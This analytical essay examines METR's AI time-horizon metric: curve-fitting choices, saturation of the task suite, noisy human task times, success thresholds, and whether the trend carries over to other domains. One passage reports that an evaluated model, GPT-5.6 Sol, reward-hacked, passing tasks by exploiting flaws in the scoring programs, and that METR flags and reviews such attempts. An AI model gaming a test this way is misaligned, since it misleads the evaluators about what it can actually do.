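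The effect of a change in success rate on the horizon depends on the slope of the curve, β. If a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 50% to 60%, and β stays the same, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, roughly the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grows by half. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes imply a β of about 0.6, so the same ten-point rise would almost double the horizon.

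The suite had few tasks with which to fit such a curve even before models neared its longest tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. One task out of 14 changes the success rate by about seven percentage points. If those tasks alone determined the horizon, at β = 1 a single extra success would lengthen it by about a third. Goel adds that most tasks in this range are machine-learning engineering or cybersecurity exercises, and that the public descriptions would let a developer buy or generate training data for these skills. He notes that OpenAI has openly targeted both areas. A developer could therefore raise its horizon a lot by improving in a narrow area. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* incorrectly gives Goel's count as the size of the whole test, which had 170 tasks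 at the time.

TH1.1 was supposed to ease the shortage of long tasks, but it was released only weeks before Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" and said METR would have to design even longer tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6: twelve hours or seven

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. TH1.1 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. The shortest takes one second and the longest takes more than 20 hours, but none takes more than 30. Barry thinks this selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, though METR's confidence intervals already allow for it. He used Claude Opus 4.6 for most of his tests because it had the longest horizon, so its fit had the least data to constrain it.

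#### Failures on very easy tasks

AI models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR's curve fits these failures poorly because its predicted success rate quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one where it gave a 50% chance. These large penalties make the fitted curve flatter.

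Barry showed the effect by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This improved Claude Opus 4.6's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The two curves nearly agree in the part of the suite with more tasks. By my reconstruction from the published horizons, both give the model about a two-in-three chance on a four-hour task. At one minute, the original curve gives it a 98% chance and the altered curve 99.7%. Beyond five or six hours, the original curve falls more slowly because it is flatter, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on tasks of a minute or less can add hours to the horizon because the suite has no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

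The Decoder reported that on TH1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. It concluded that the model's strength was mainly in longer tasks. A curve that is too flat would also produce this pattern, by raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon.

Barry tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Of the curves he compared, an ordinary logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for every model apparently added more noise than information. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little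 over eight hours.

#### The correction of March 2026

The regularization error had flattened the curves too. METR's procedure subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the quantity it was maximizing, which pushed every slope towards zero. A flatter curve moves the 50% point away from the middle of the tasks. This lengthens the horizons of strong models, whose 50% point is near the long end, and shortens those of weak models. The error therefore made the trend too steep.

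On 3 March, METR effectively removed the penalty by making its weight negligible. The largest correction, 20%, is about a third of a doubling, or 42 days of progress at 131 days per doubling. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction, so the other problems in Barry's note are additional to the one it fixed.

#### Five public research tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. About 15% are public, including all five RE-Bench problems in TH1.1. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, that drop equals more than three months of progress.

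Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The problems involve optimizing something, such as the speed of a program, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. Barry therefore thinks the scores are probably genuine. If they are, neither 12 hours nor 7 is wrong, and the gap between them shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

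#### Task lengths that are too long

METR's procedure treats the length of each task as known. Barry used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that 80% of individual completion times were within about a factor of three of the true length. Researchers' estimates, which METR uses for most of the long tasks, were within a factor of four 80% of the time.

Such errors tend to make the longest tasks in the suite look longer than they are. Suppose the suite contains many tasks that really take 8 hours and few that take 32. A task listed at 16 hours is then more likely to be an overestimated 8-hour task than an underestimated 32-hour one. A model that completes the longest listed tasks therefore gets credit for more hours than those tasks really take.

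Barry estimated the size of this bias in two ways. He first capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. He then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which measures the effect of noise by adding more of it. He made 200 altered copies of the data at each of several noise levels, recorded how the horizon rose with the noise, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. On the private tasks alone, it lowered the horizon by 26%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Barry concludes that the reduction is roughly 25–40% with METR's usual curve.

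He warns against taking these numbers too literally, since SIMEX extrapolates to a level of noise at which there are no data. When he added as much noise as the lengths probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. He could not rule out any true reduction between zero and 60%. But the adjustment did bring the curves closer together. On the full suite, the four curves for which it worked gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, which makes the original 12 hours look high.

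### What this does to a trend

The newest model is the hardest to measure and also has the most influence on the slope. A point's leverage is how far the fitted line moves at that point's date when the point moves by one unit. Adding Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, to the five 2025 models in the earlier regression gives it a leverage of 0.58, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5, which is near the middle of the dates. If the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is one doubling too high, the end of the line rises by more than half a doubling.

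The table shows how the trend changes with each value for this one model, with the other five horizons unchanged. Each projection starts from the horizon in its row.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time of the six-model fit (days) | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 h 59 min | 107 | March 2027 |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 125 | August 2027 |
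| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 128 | September 2027 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 145 | January 2028 |
| Upper end of METR's interval | 66 h | 68 | May 2026 |

*The other five horizons are METR's values from January 2026, before the correction.*

The projected date moves by ten months between METR's estimate and the lowest adjusted value. Keeping the other five models fixed is a fairly mild simplification, because Barry found that noise in the task lengths had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. An upward bias limited to the newest models therefore looks like a recent acceleration. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

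Errors that affect all models distort the trend much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with uncertain human times, accounting for people who failed a task, tasks that only a few people attempted, and tasks whose lengths are guesses. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, whereas Barry's adjustments lowered them. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

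METR's estimate of the doubling time might be too long if it gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those people would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the listed lengths of the hard tasks would be too short, and METR would have underestimated the horizons of the newest models. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error without data on who attempted which task, and asks METR to provide it.

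### Two models beyond the end of the suite

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph. It gave the horizon as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper limit of that interval is almost twice the length of the longest task in the suite. METR also added a notice to its page of current values that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

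A small difference in results is enough to span that interval. If the slope is the same as for Claude Opus 4.6 and each of the suite's 31 longest tasks takes 16 hours, a model with a horizon of 8.5 hours would succeed on about 13 of them, one with a horizon of 16 hours on about half, and one with a horizon of 55 hours on about 21. The two ends of the interval therefore differ by about eight tasks, which is equivalent to almost a year of progress at 131 days per doubling.

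Some commentators said that Mythos had broken the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite had run out of hard tasks only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right that the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more data. But it depends on the slope of the same fitted curve, so it is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to failures on very easy tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

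A stricter success rate gives a shorter time horizon, which leaves more room below the longest tasks, but measuring it requires a suite with far fewer faulty tasks. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, that they would have to be very short, and that faulty tasks could easily distort the result. If one task in 50 has a mistake that makes success impossible, even a perfect model cannot reach 99% on the suite.

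In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. It looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR flags suspicious attempts with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them and settle the score.

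The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The choice of scoring rule would matter less for a weaker model, because many honest failures on long tasks would still limit its horizon. When a model is near the limit of the suite, reclassifying some attempts as successes can remove most of the failures that kept its horizon finite. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times as long as the longest task, so it is very weak evidence of what the model can do. Depending on the scoring rule, adding GPT-5.6 Sol to a trend can show either a slowdown or an explosive acceleration.

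### Longer tasks

Developers can make a harder test, but this gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked by the price of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make. Long tasks are especially expensive because somebody has to time people on them. Having three people complete each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work, not counting failed attempts or the time to write the tasks. Developers can instead ask experts what a model can do. Anthropic, for instance, asked researchers whether Claude could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.

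METR responded by publishing TH2 on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the lengths of TH2's much longer new tasks are estimates. Using estimates means METR doesn't have to time people for weeks, but it makes the task lengths noisy again. If the estimates for the new tasks are as uncertain as those in TH1.1, one in five is off by more than a factor of four. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

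The Information reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, for the new results. This falls between METR's two earlier values for recent models on TH1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America also describes continued exponential improvement, though with weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. This is good evidence that the fast pace of early 2026 was mostly real. If it had come mainly from a shortage of hard tasks, a suite with much longer tasks should have shown a return towards the old doubling time of six or seven months.

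The new results also allow a rough check on Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. If horizons double every 110 days, a frontier model released 210 days earlier, on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, would have a horizon of 10.6 hours. That is close to METR's 12 hours and higher than most of Barry's alternatives, but it does not rule those alternatives out, because a "working week" is a round figure, the two suites contain different tasks, and a single model can easily be half a doubling off the trend. The upper end of METR's old interval, 66 hours, fits the new results less well, because it would put Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of a model that OpenAI released seven months later.

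## What a doubling of task length measures

A suite with longer tasks lets METR place the newest models on its graph, but it doesn't show whether each doubling of task length is an equal gain in ability. A straight line on the graph shows only that each doubling has taken about the same calendar time. Going from three-minute to six-minute tasks could be easy for AI and going from three hours to six very hard, but the axis would give both steps the same height. Extending the line to make a forecast assumes that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones.

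### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Moss also used.

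Their fit gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and the model's chance of success p follows from

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − βd.

The difficulty d is high for tasks that only the strongest models solve and low for tasks that nearly every model solves. The fit also includes a curve, the same for all models, that links difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The curve can bend, but predicted difficulty never falls as human time increases. Individual tasks can be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and related tasks can share a deviation from it. The calculation alternates between using the curve to improve the estimates of difficulty and ability and using those estimates to redraw the curve.

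The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, though both are tenfold increases in length. Suppose that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and a fifth of a unit inside it, and that models gain one unit of ability every 200 days. They would go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks in a little over four months, and from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks in about 22 months.

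Nguyen and Fithian tested the bent curve five times, each time fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The bent curve did better on all 12 measures than a logistic curve with one shared slope, the version Barry had found most accurate. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch changes the GPT-4 era of the graph far more than its recent end.

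Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, so neither forces the horizons to grow exponentially over time. They found that the abilities from their fit, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. By drawing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR seems to have measured ability on its task suite and expressed it in minutes.

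This supports the trend, because a doubling of METR's published horizon then means roughly the same gain in the odds of success anywhere on the graph. The task lengths used as labels are less reliable. A forecaster who says that a future model will manage month-long tasks has to know how difficulty grows with task length beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight part of the curve. If the curve has another flat stretch between a week and a month, models will cross that range quickly, and if it is steep there, they will take longer than the trend implies.

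### Horizons from accuracy alone

A model's overall accuracy already contains much of the information in its time horizon. In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel recalculated the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, without using its results on individual tasks. He fixed the slope β at 0.7 for every model and still got the exponential trend. He suspected that METR's logistic curve produced the trend almost by itself.

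His result follows from simple arithmetic. The tasks in TH1.1 range from one second to between 20 and 30 hours, which is 16 to 17 doublings. If they were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A model that solves the shorter tasks and fails the longer ones would then double its horizon whenever its score rose by about six percentage points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds the same rate in METR's data. A commenter on Goel's essay gives scores of about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine points between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a tripling of the horizon, so the same seven months of progress can look modest when measured by score and dramatic when measured by horizon.

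A METR researcher replied that the logistic curve does not cause the exponential trend, because other curves also produce one. The researcher attributed the trend mainly to tasks spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores that rise at a roughly steady rate. METR chose the tasks, but the steady rise is a finding about AI. If models had stopped improving in 2025, their horizons would have stopped growing too, whatever curve METR used. Goel accepted that the choice of curve probably did not matter.

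The conversion also requires longer tasks to be harder for AI, and the evidence for this is weaker than METR's headline figure suggests. In that figure, human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success. When a commenter left out the SWAA items, this fell to 51%, although the slope of the relationship hardly changed. One of the researchers behind SWAA replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this percentage. If every task took people 47 minutes, human time could not explain any of the variation. That is correct, but it also means that the 83% is a poor guide to how well length predicts difficulty among tasks of an hour or more.

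### Does AI capability have a scale?

To say how fast AI is improving, or whether one advance was bigger than another, we need an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Lewis argues more broadly from the link between scores and horizons that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

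The ECI rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, and Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes. Readers can't determine from either axis how large a gain in capability is. The spacing of ECI scores depends on an assumed formula that converts benchmark percentages into capability, and other formulas can fit the same percentages about equally well.

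Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. He could answer a times-table question much faster than a child who still has to calculate the answer, but he might need weeks of study for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can do quickly. Few would say that these people's abilities differ by the same factor as their times. Research on human test-takers supports him, finding that completion times are roughly lognormal and that differences in ability multiply them. On this view, a steady gain in AI ability shows up as exponential growth in task length when length is measured in human hours.

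Lewis's sharpest example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon went from 293 to 719 minutes, so this one update added more minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined. He admits that the example may be unfair, because the newest measurements are very noisy and the same step in the 80% horizon was only 40% as large as everything before it. The example is also no evidence against METR's numbers, because any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its entire previous total. It is a good test of whether someone believes that capability is proportional to minutes, since anyone who does must accept that this update improved AI more than all earlier progress combined.

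#### A possible kink where two sets of tasks meet

Lewis also thinks an uneven scale could explain the apparent speed-up in 2024. A typical HCAST task requires many small steps, each perhaps as simple as a SWAA item. A model that gets 90% of single steps right completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and one that gets 95% right completes it 60% of the time. A small difference on SWAA therefore becomes a large difference on HCAST. Even if models improved at a constant rate, their measured progress would speed up as the measurement shifted from SWAA to HCAST.

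Lewis suspects something similar in the ECI. The benchmarks released from 2024 on separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models had just learned. If he is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems. He calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The explanation also doesn't fit the timing on METR's graph well. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, but GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023, well past the longest SWAA item.

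#### Which forecasts need a scale

The lack of an interval scale most undermines statements such as "AI capability is growing exponentially" or "progress is twice as fast as before", because they are about amounts of capability and could be false on another equally defensible scale. But people can check a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by a certain date without knowing how much capability a month represents. They can give models such tasks when the date comes.

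The choice of scale still affects the date a forecaster arrives at. Progress that is a straight line on a logarithmic scale of task length in hours is curved on most other scales, so extending a straight line on each scale gives a different date. The best argument for the logarithmic scale is that progress has been roughly straight on it since 2019.

### Why people still use hours

Goel criticizes how people use METR's graph, but he considers task length much more meaningful than accuracy. The economic effects of automation depend on what work AI can take over, and people already measure and pay for work by the hour. A score of 75% means little to someone who hasn't seen the test, and it can't be compared with a score on a harder test. An hour of skilled work means roughly the same thing even after METR changes its task suite, and employers can identify which tasks in their office take an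 hour.

The METR researcher who defended the benchmark against a commenter's doubts about the scale also gave a reason why equal ratios of time might be natural steps. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, each level multiplies the time by some factor. This supports a logarithmic axis for task length, and it is compatible with Lewis's view that ability may be rising steadily.

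The researcher did not expect a model with twice the horizon to feel twice as good. Its user steps in half as often, but each time has about twice as much code to understand and more complicated failures to deal with. The researcher guessed that on tasks much longer than the horizon, a doubling might speed up the work by a factor of only about 1.2. At that rate, five doublings would make the horizon 32 times as long but the work only about 2.5 times as fast. The horizon helps describe which tasks a model can do, but forecasting the model's effects requires a separate estimate of the value of longer tasks.

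### Errors in the human times

Task lengths in hours are only as reliable as METR's measurements of how long people take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at a task, and only the successful ones count towards its length. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task the contributor wrote, METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

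The same contributor explains how leaving out failures can hide very long tasks. If one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, the lengths METR obtains from successful attempts will be about the same, presumably because few people work on one task for days. The geometric means of the full ranges are about 5 and 39 hours, so the second task would be three doublings longer than its listed length.

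A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Lewis notes that on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired. If METR had used its own engineers as the standard, it would have listed these tasks as about a tenth as long.

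Such errors affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons. If all the task lengths are wrong by the same factor, the line shifts but its slope stays the same.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis confirms this for several plausible errors. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, so random errors in the times matter much less than systematic ones.

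An error that grows with task length is more serious, as METR's Tom Cunningham has warned. It affects the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones, which changes the slope of the trend line. The size of the effect depends on the fitting window. The table shows the effect for the rise in the TH1.1 horizon from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Actual length of the tasks listed at about five hours | Doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (days) |
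|---|---|
| Half the listed length | 193 |
| The listed length | 113 |
| Twice the listed length | 80 |

*The calculation assumes that tasks listed at one hour have the right length.*

If the five-hour tasks are half as long as listed, the fast pace of 2025 disappears and the doubling time for that year is close to METR's 196 days for the whole series. The same mistake would hardly change the slope of the whole series since GPT-2. ErnestScribbler's result therefore supports the long-run trend much better than it supports a recent speed-up. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks, a bias that would also grow with task length.

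### Why half of the time?

A time horizon also depends on the success rate used to define it. A 50% success rate would be too low for work such as running a company's payroll. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

However, a model tends to either succeed consistently or fail consistently at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each attempt succeeded independently with the probability the logistic curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. This consistency helps users who can find out in advance which tasks suit the model, but it also means that retrying after a failure helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

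METR's formula gives the task length for any other success rate p as

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon. The table applies it to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, using slopes close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = 1) and Claude Opus 4.6 (β = 0.6).

| Required success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 71 minutes |
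| 95% | 38 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

As long as β stays the same from model to model, requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend line without changing its slope, so the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. This is why the first METR paper found almost equal doubling times for the two. If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling every 96 days, while the 80% horizon rose from 15 to about 70 minutes, doubling every 156 days. The difference between these doubling times is only a rough estimate, because the values come from two versions of the suite and failures on very easy tasks distort β. Even so, the doubling time of the 50% horizon isn't a safe assumption for forecasting when AI will do tasks reliably.

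#### The dispute over the 80% horizon

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be about 4 minutes instead of 42. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of success on half of the one-hour tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. On a task midway between them in difficulty, it would have about an 88% chance, so an hour seems to be within its 80% horizon, even though its average success rate over all one-hour tasks is only 74%.

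Moss is right that the two numbers differ, but METR's curve should already give the average, because METR fits it to the successes and failures on all the tasks together, and variation in difficulty makes it flatter. Nguyen and Fithian modelled that variation and averaged over it. For the strongest models, they got nearly the same success rates as the ordinary logistic curve with a shared slope. This is good evidence against a tenfold error, at least if the 80% horizon means the task length at which average success is 80%.

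METR's researchers have their own doubts about the 80% horizon. Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), calls it something of an afterthought and says a more flexible curve would be better. The alternatives Barry tried for METR (2026) raised the 80% horizons of recent models, whereas Moss's correction lowers them. Moss says even a tenfold error would move the forecasts by at most about a year, because it would shift the whole line.

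#### Why not 99%?

Marcus also points out that METR has no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. The formula can produce a number for 99%, but that number is unreliable, since the table shows that a moderate change in β cuts it from 7 minutes to 20 seconds. A direct measurement would take more tasks than METR has. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is at least 80% on tasks of some length, METR would need 14 tasks of that length and no failures. A success rate of 95% would require 59 tasks without a failure, and 99% would require 299. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. Repeating the same tasks would not help much, because a model's attempts at one task usually have the same result.

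People don't succeed 99% of the time on long tasks either, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human reliability instead of a fixed success rate. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The faster pace doesn't necessarily mean that AI is catching up with people faster than METR's graph suggests. When two curves fall at similar rates, a small rise in one moves their crossing point a long way. If all the slopes stay constant and human success falls with task length 72% as fast as AI success does, that accounts for the whole difference between doubling times of 6.8 and 1.9 months. The human curve also depends on when METR's paid testers gave up, and people with more at stake might have persisted longer.

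## From task length to general progress

METR's horizons come from a single suite of mostly software tasks, but people often quote them as a measure of AI in general. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) described the seven-month doubling in task length as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also goes from task length to general capability, with much larger numbers. They fit a doubling time of about seven months to METR's 80% horizons from 2019 to 2025 and write that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year. Extending the curve to 2030, they get AI with about 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5.

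A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the forecast's arithmetic is correct. But the 5,000-fold growth is in task length. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes on METR's first suite, and 200 times that is 83 hours. The forecast therefore describes a model that succeeds four times out of five on software tasks that take a person about two working weeks. That would be a large advance, and people could eventually check it, which they could not do for a claim that a model is "200 times more capable".

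To derive their headline from the time horizon, O'Neill and colleagues must assume that growth will continue at the same pace until 2030. They must also assume that a task twice as long requires twice the capability, although AI capability has no agreed interval scale and Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold increases in length are much easier for AI than others. Finally, they must assume that progress on METR's tasks matches progress in other fields and that success on a test carries over to ordinary work. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge only the last problem, saying that whether the trend applies to real-world tasks "remains to be seen".

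### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. For many of them, METR had only an overall percentage for each AI model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. METR therefore used the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon at which the curve predicts the published score.

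| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own suite | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software (separate method) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

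METR found no growth that was clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields, which is evidence that the trend on its own suite is not peculiar to those 170 tasks. Computer use was about two years behind the fields in the first row. This is consistent with its horizons being 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. Trouble controlling the mouse may explain part of the lag. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks, but METR doubts that this explains the poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure.

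The borrowed slope can distort growth rates. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark are equally long and the best score rises from 50% to 90%. The odds of success rise ninefold, which implies 3.7 doublings of the horizon under the borrowed slope. If the benchmark's true slope is twice as steep, the horizon has doubled only 1.8 times. METR found that the shortcut made progress look too fast on LiveCodeBench, where separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions allowed it to compare the shortcut with a proper fit.

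The choice of benchmarks could also favour fast-moving fields. METR notes that researchers tend to publish a benchmark when they expect models to make progress on it soon. These benchmarks test few of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### What similar slopes can support

If two fields have the same doubling time T but start from different levels, their trend lines are

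log₂ h₁ = a₁ + t/T and log₂ h₂ = a₂ + t/T.

The lines are parallel, so the ratio of the horizons stays at 2^(a₁ − a₂), and the second field lags the first by T × (a₁ − a₂) in reaching any given horizon. A forecaster with evidence of parallel lines can say that AI is improving at a similar pace in both fields and that the weaker one follows after a fixed delay.

Parallel lines don't support a claim like "AI can now do two-hour tasks". In mid-2025, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software could be expected to have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on computer-use tasks. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's task suite.

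The level of each horizon matters a lot for a job that combines several skills. Suppose a job needs hour-long software tasks and hour-long computer-use tasks, and a model's horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. The model already has the first skill. The second is 4.9 doublings away, which takes 20 months if computer use doubles every four months and more than eight years if it improves at the pace of Tesla's driving software. This is why METR expects the date of automation to depend on the last skills that AI acquires. Its study included too few fields with short horizons to show whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

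Several fields were growing exponentially, but even the fast ones had quite different doubling times. A horizon that doubles every six months grows 4-fold in one year and 16-fold in two, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in one year and 4,096-fold in two.

In other fields, a time horizon means little because longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. METR did not treat this as a real horizon, because a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, though price should roughly track the hours of work. Kwa later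 wrote that he still did not know why.

Marcus is therefore right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things people do in 16 hours. His example, watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly, shows how hard it is to guess which tasks a model can't do. The video results suggest the film's length would not be the main obstacle.

### How test tasks differ from a job

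Suppose a programmer spends three hours fixing a company's billing software. In a test version of this task, the instructions describe the fault, and a program checks the repair. At the company, the programmer may spend half the time finding out which customers are affected and asking a colleague which pricing rule applies. A wrong charge may also be hard to undo.

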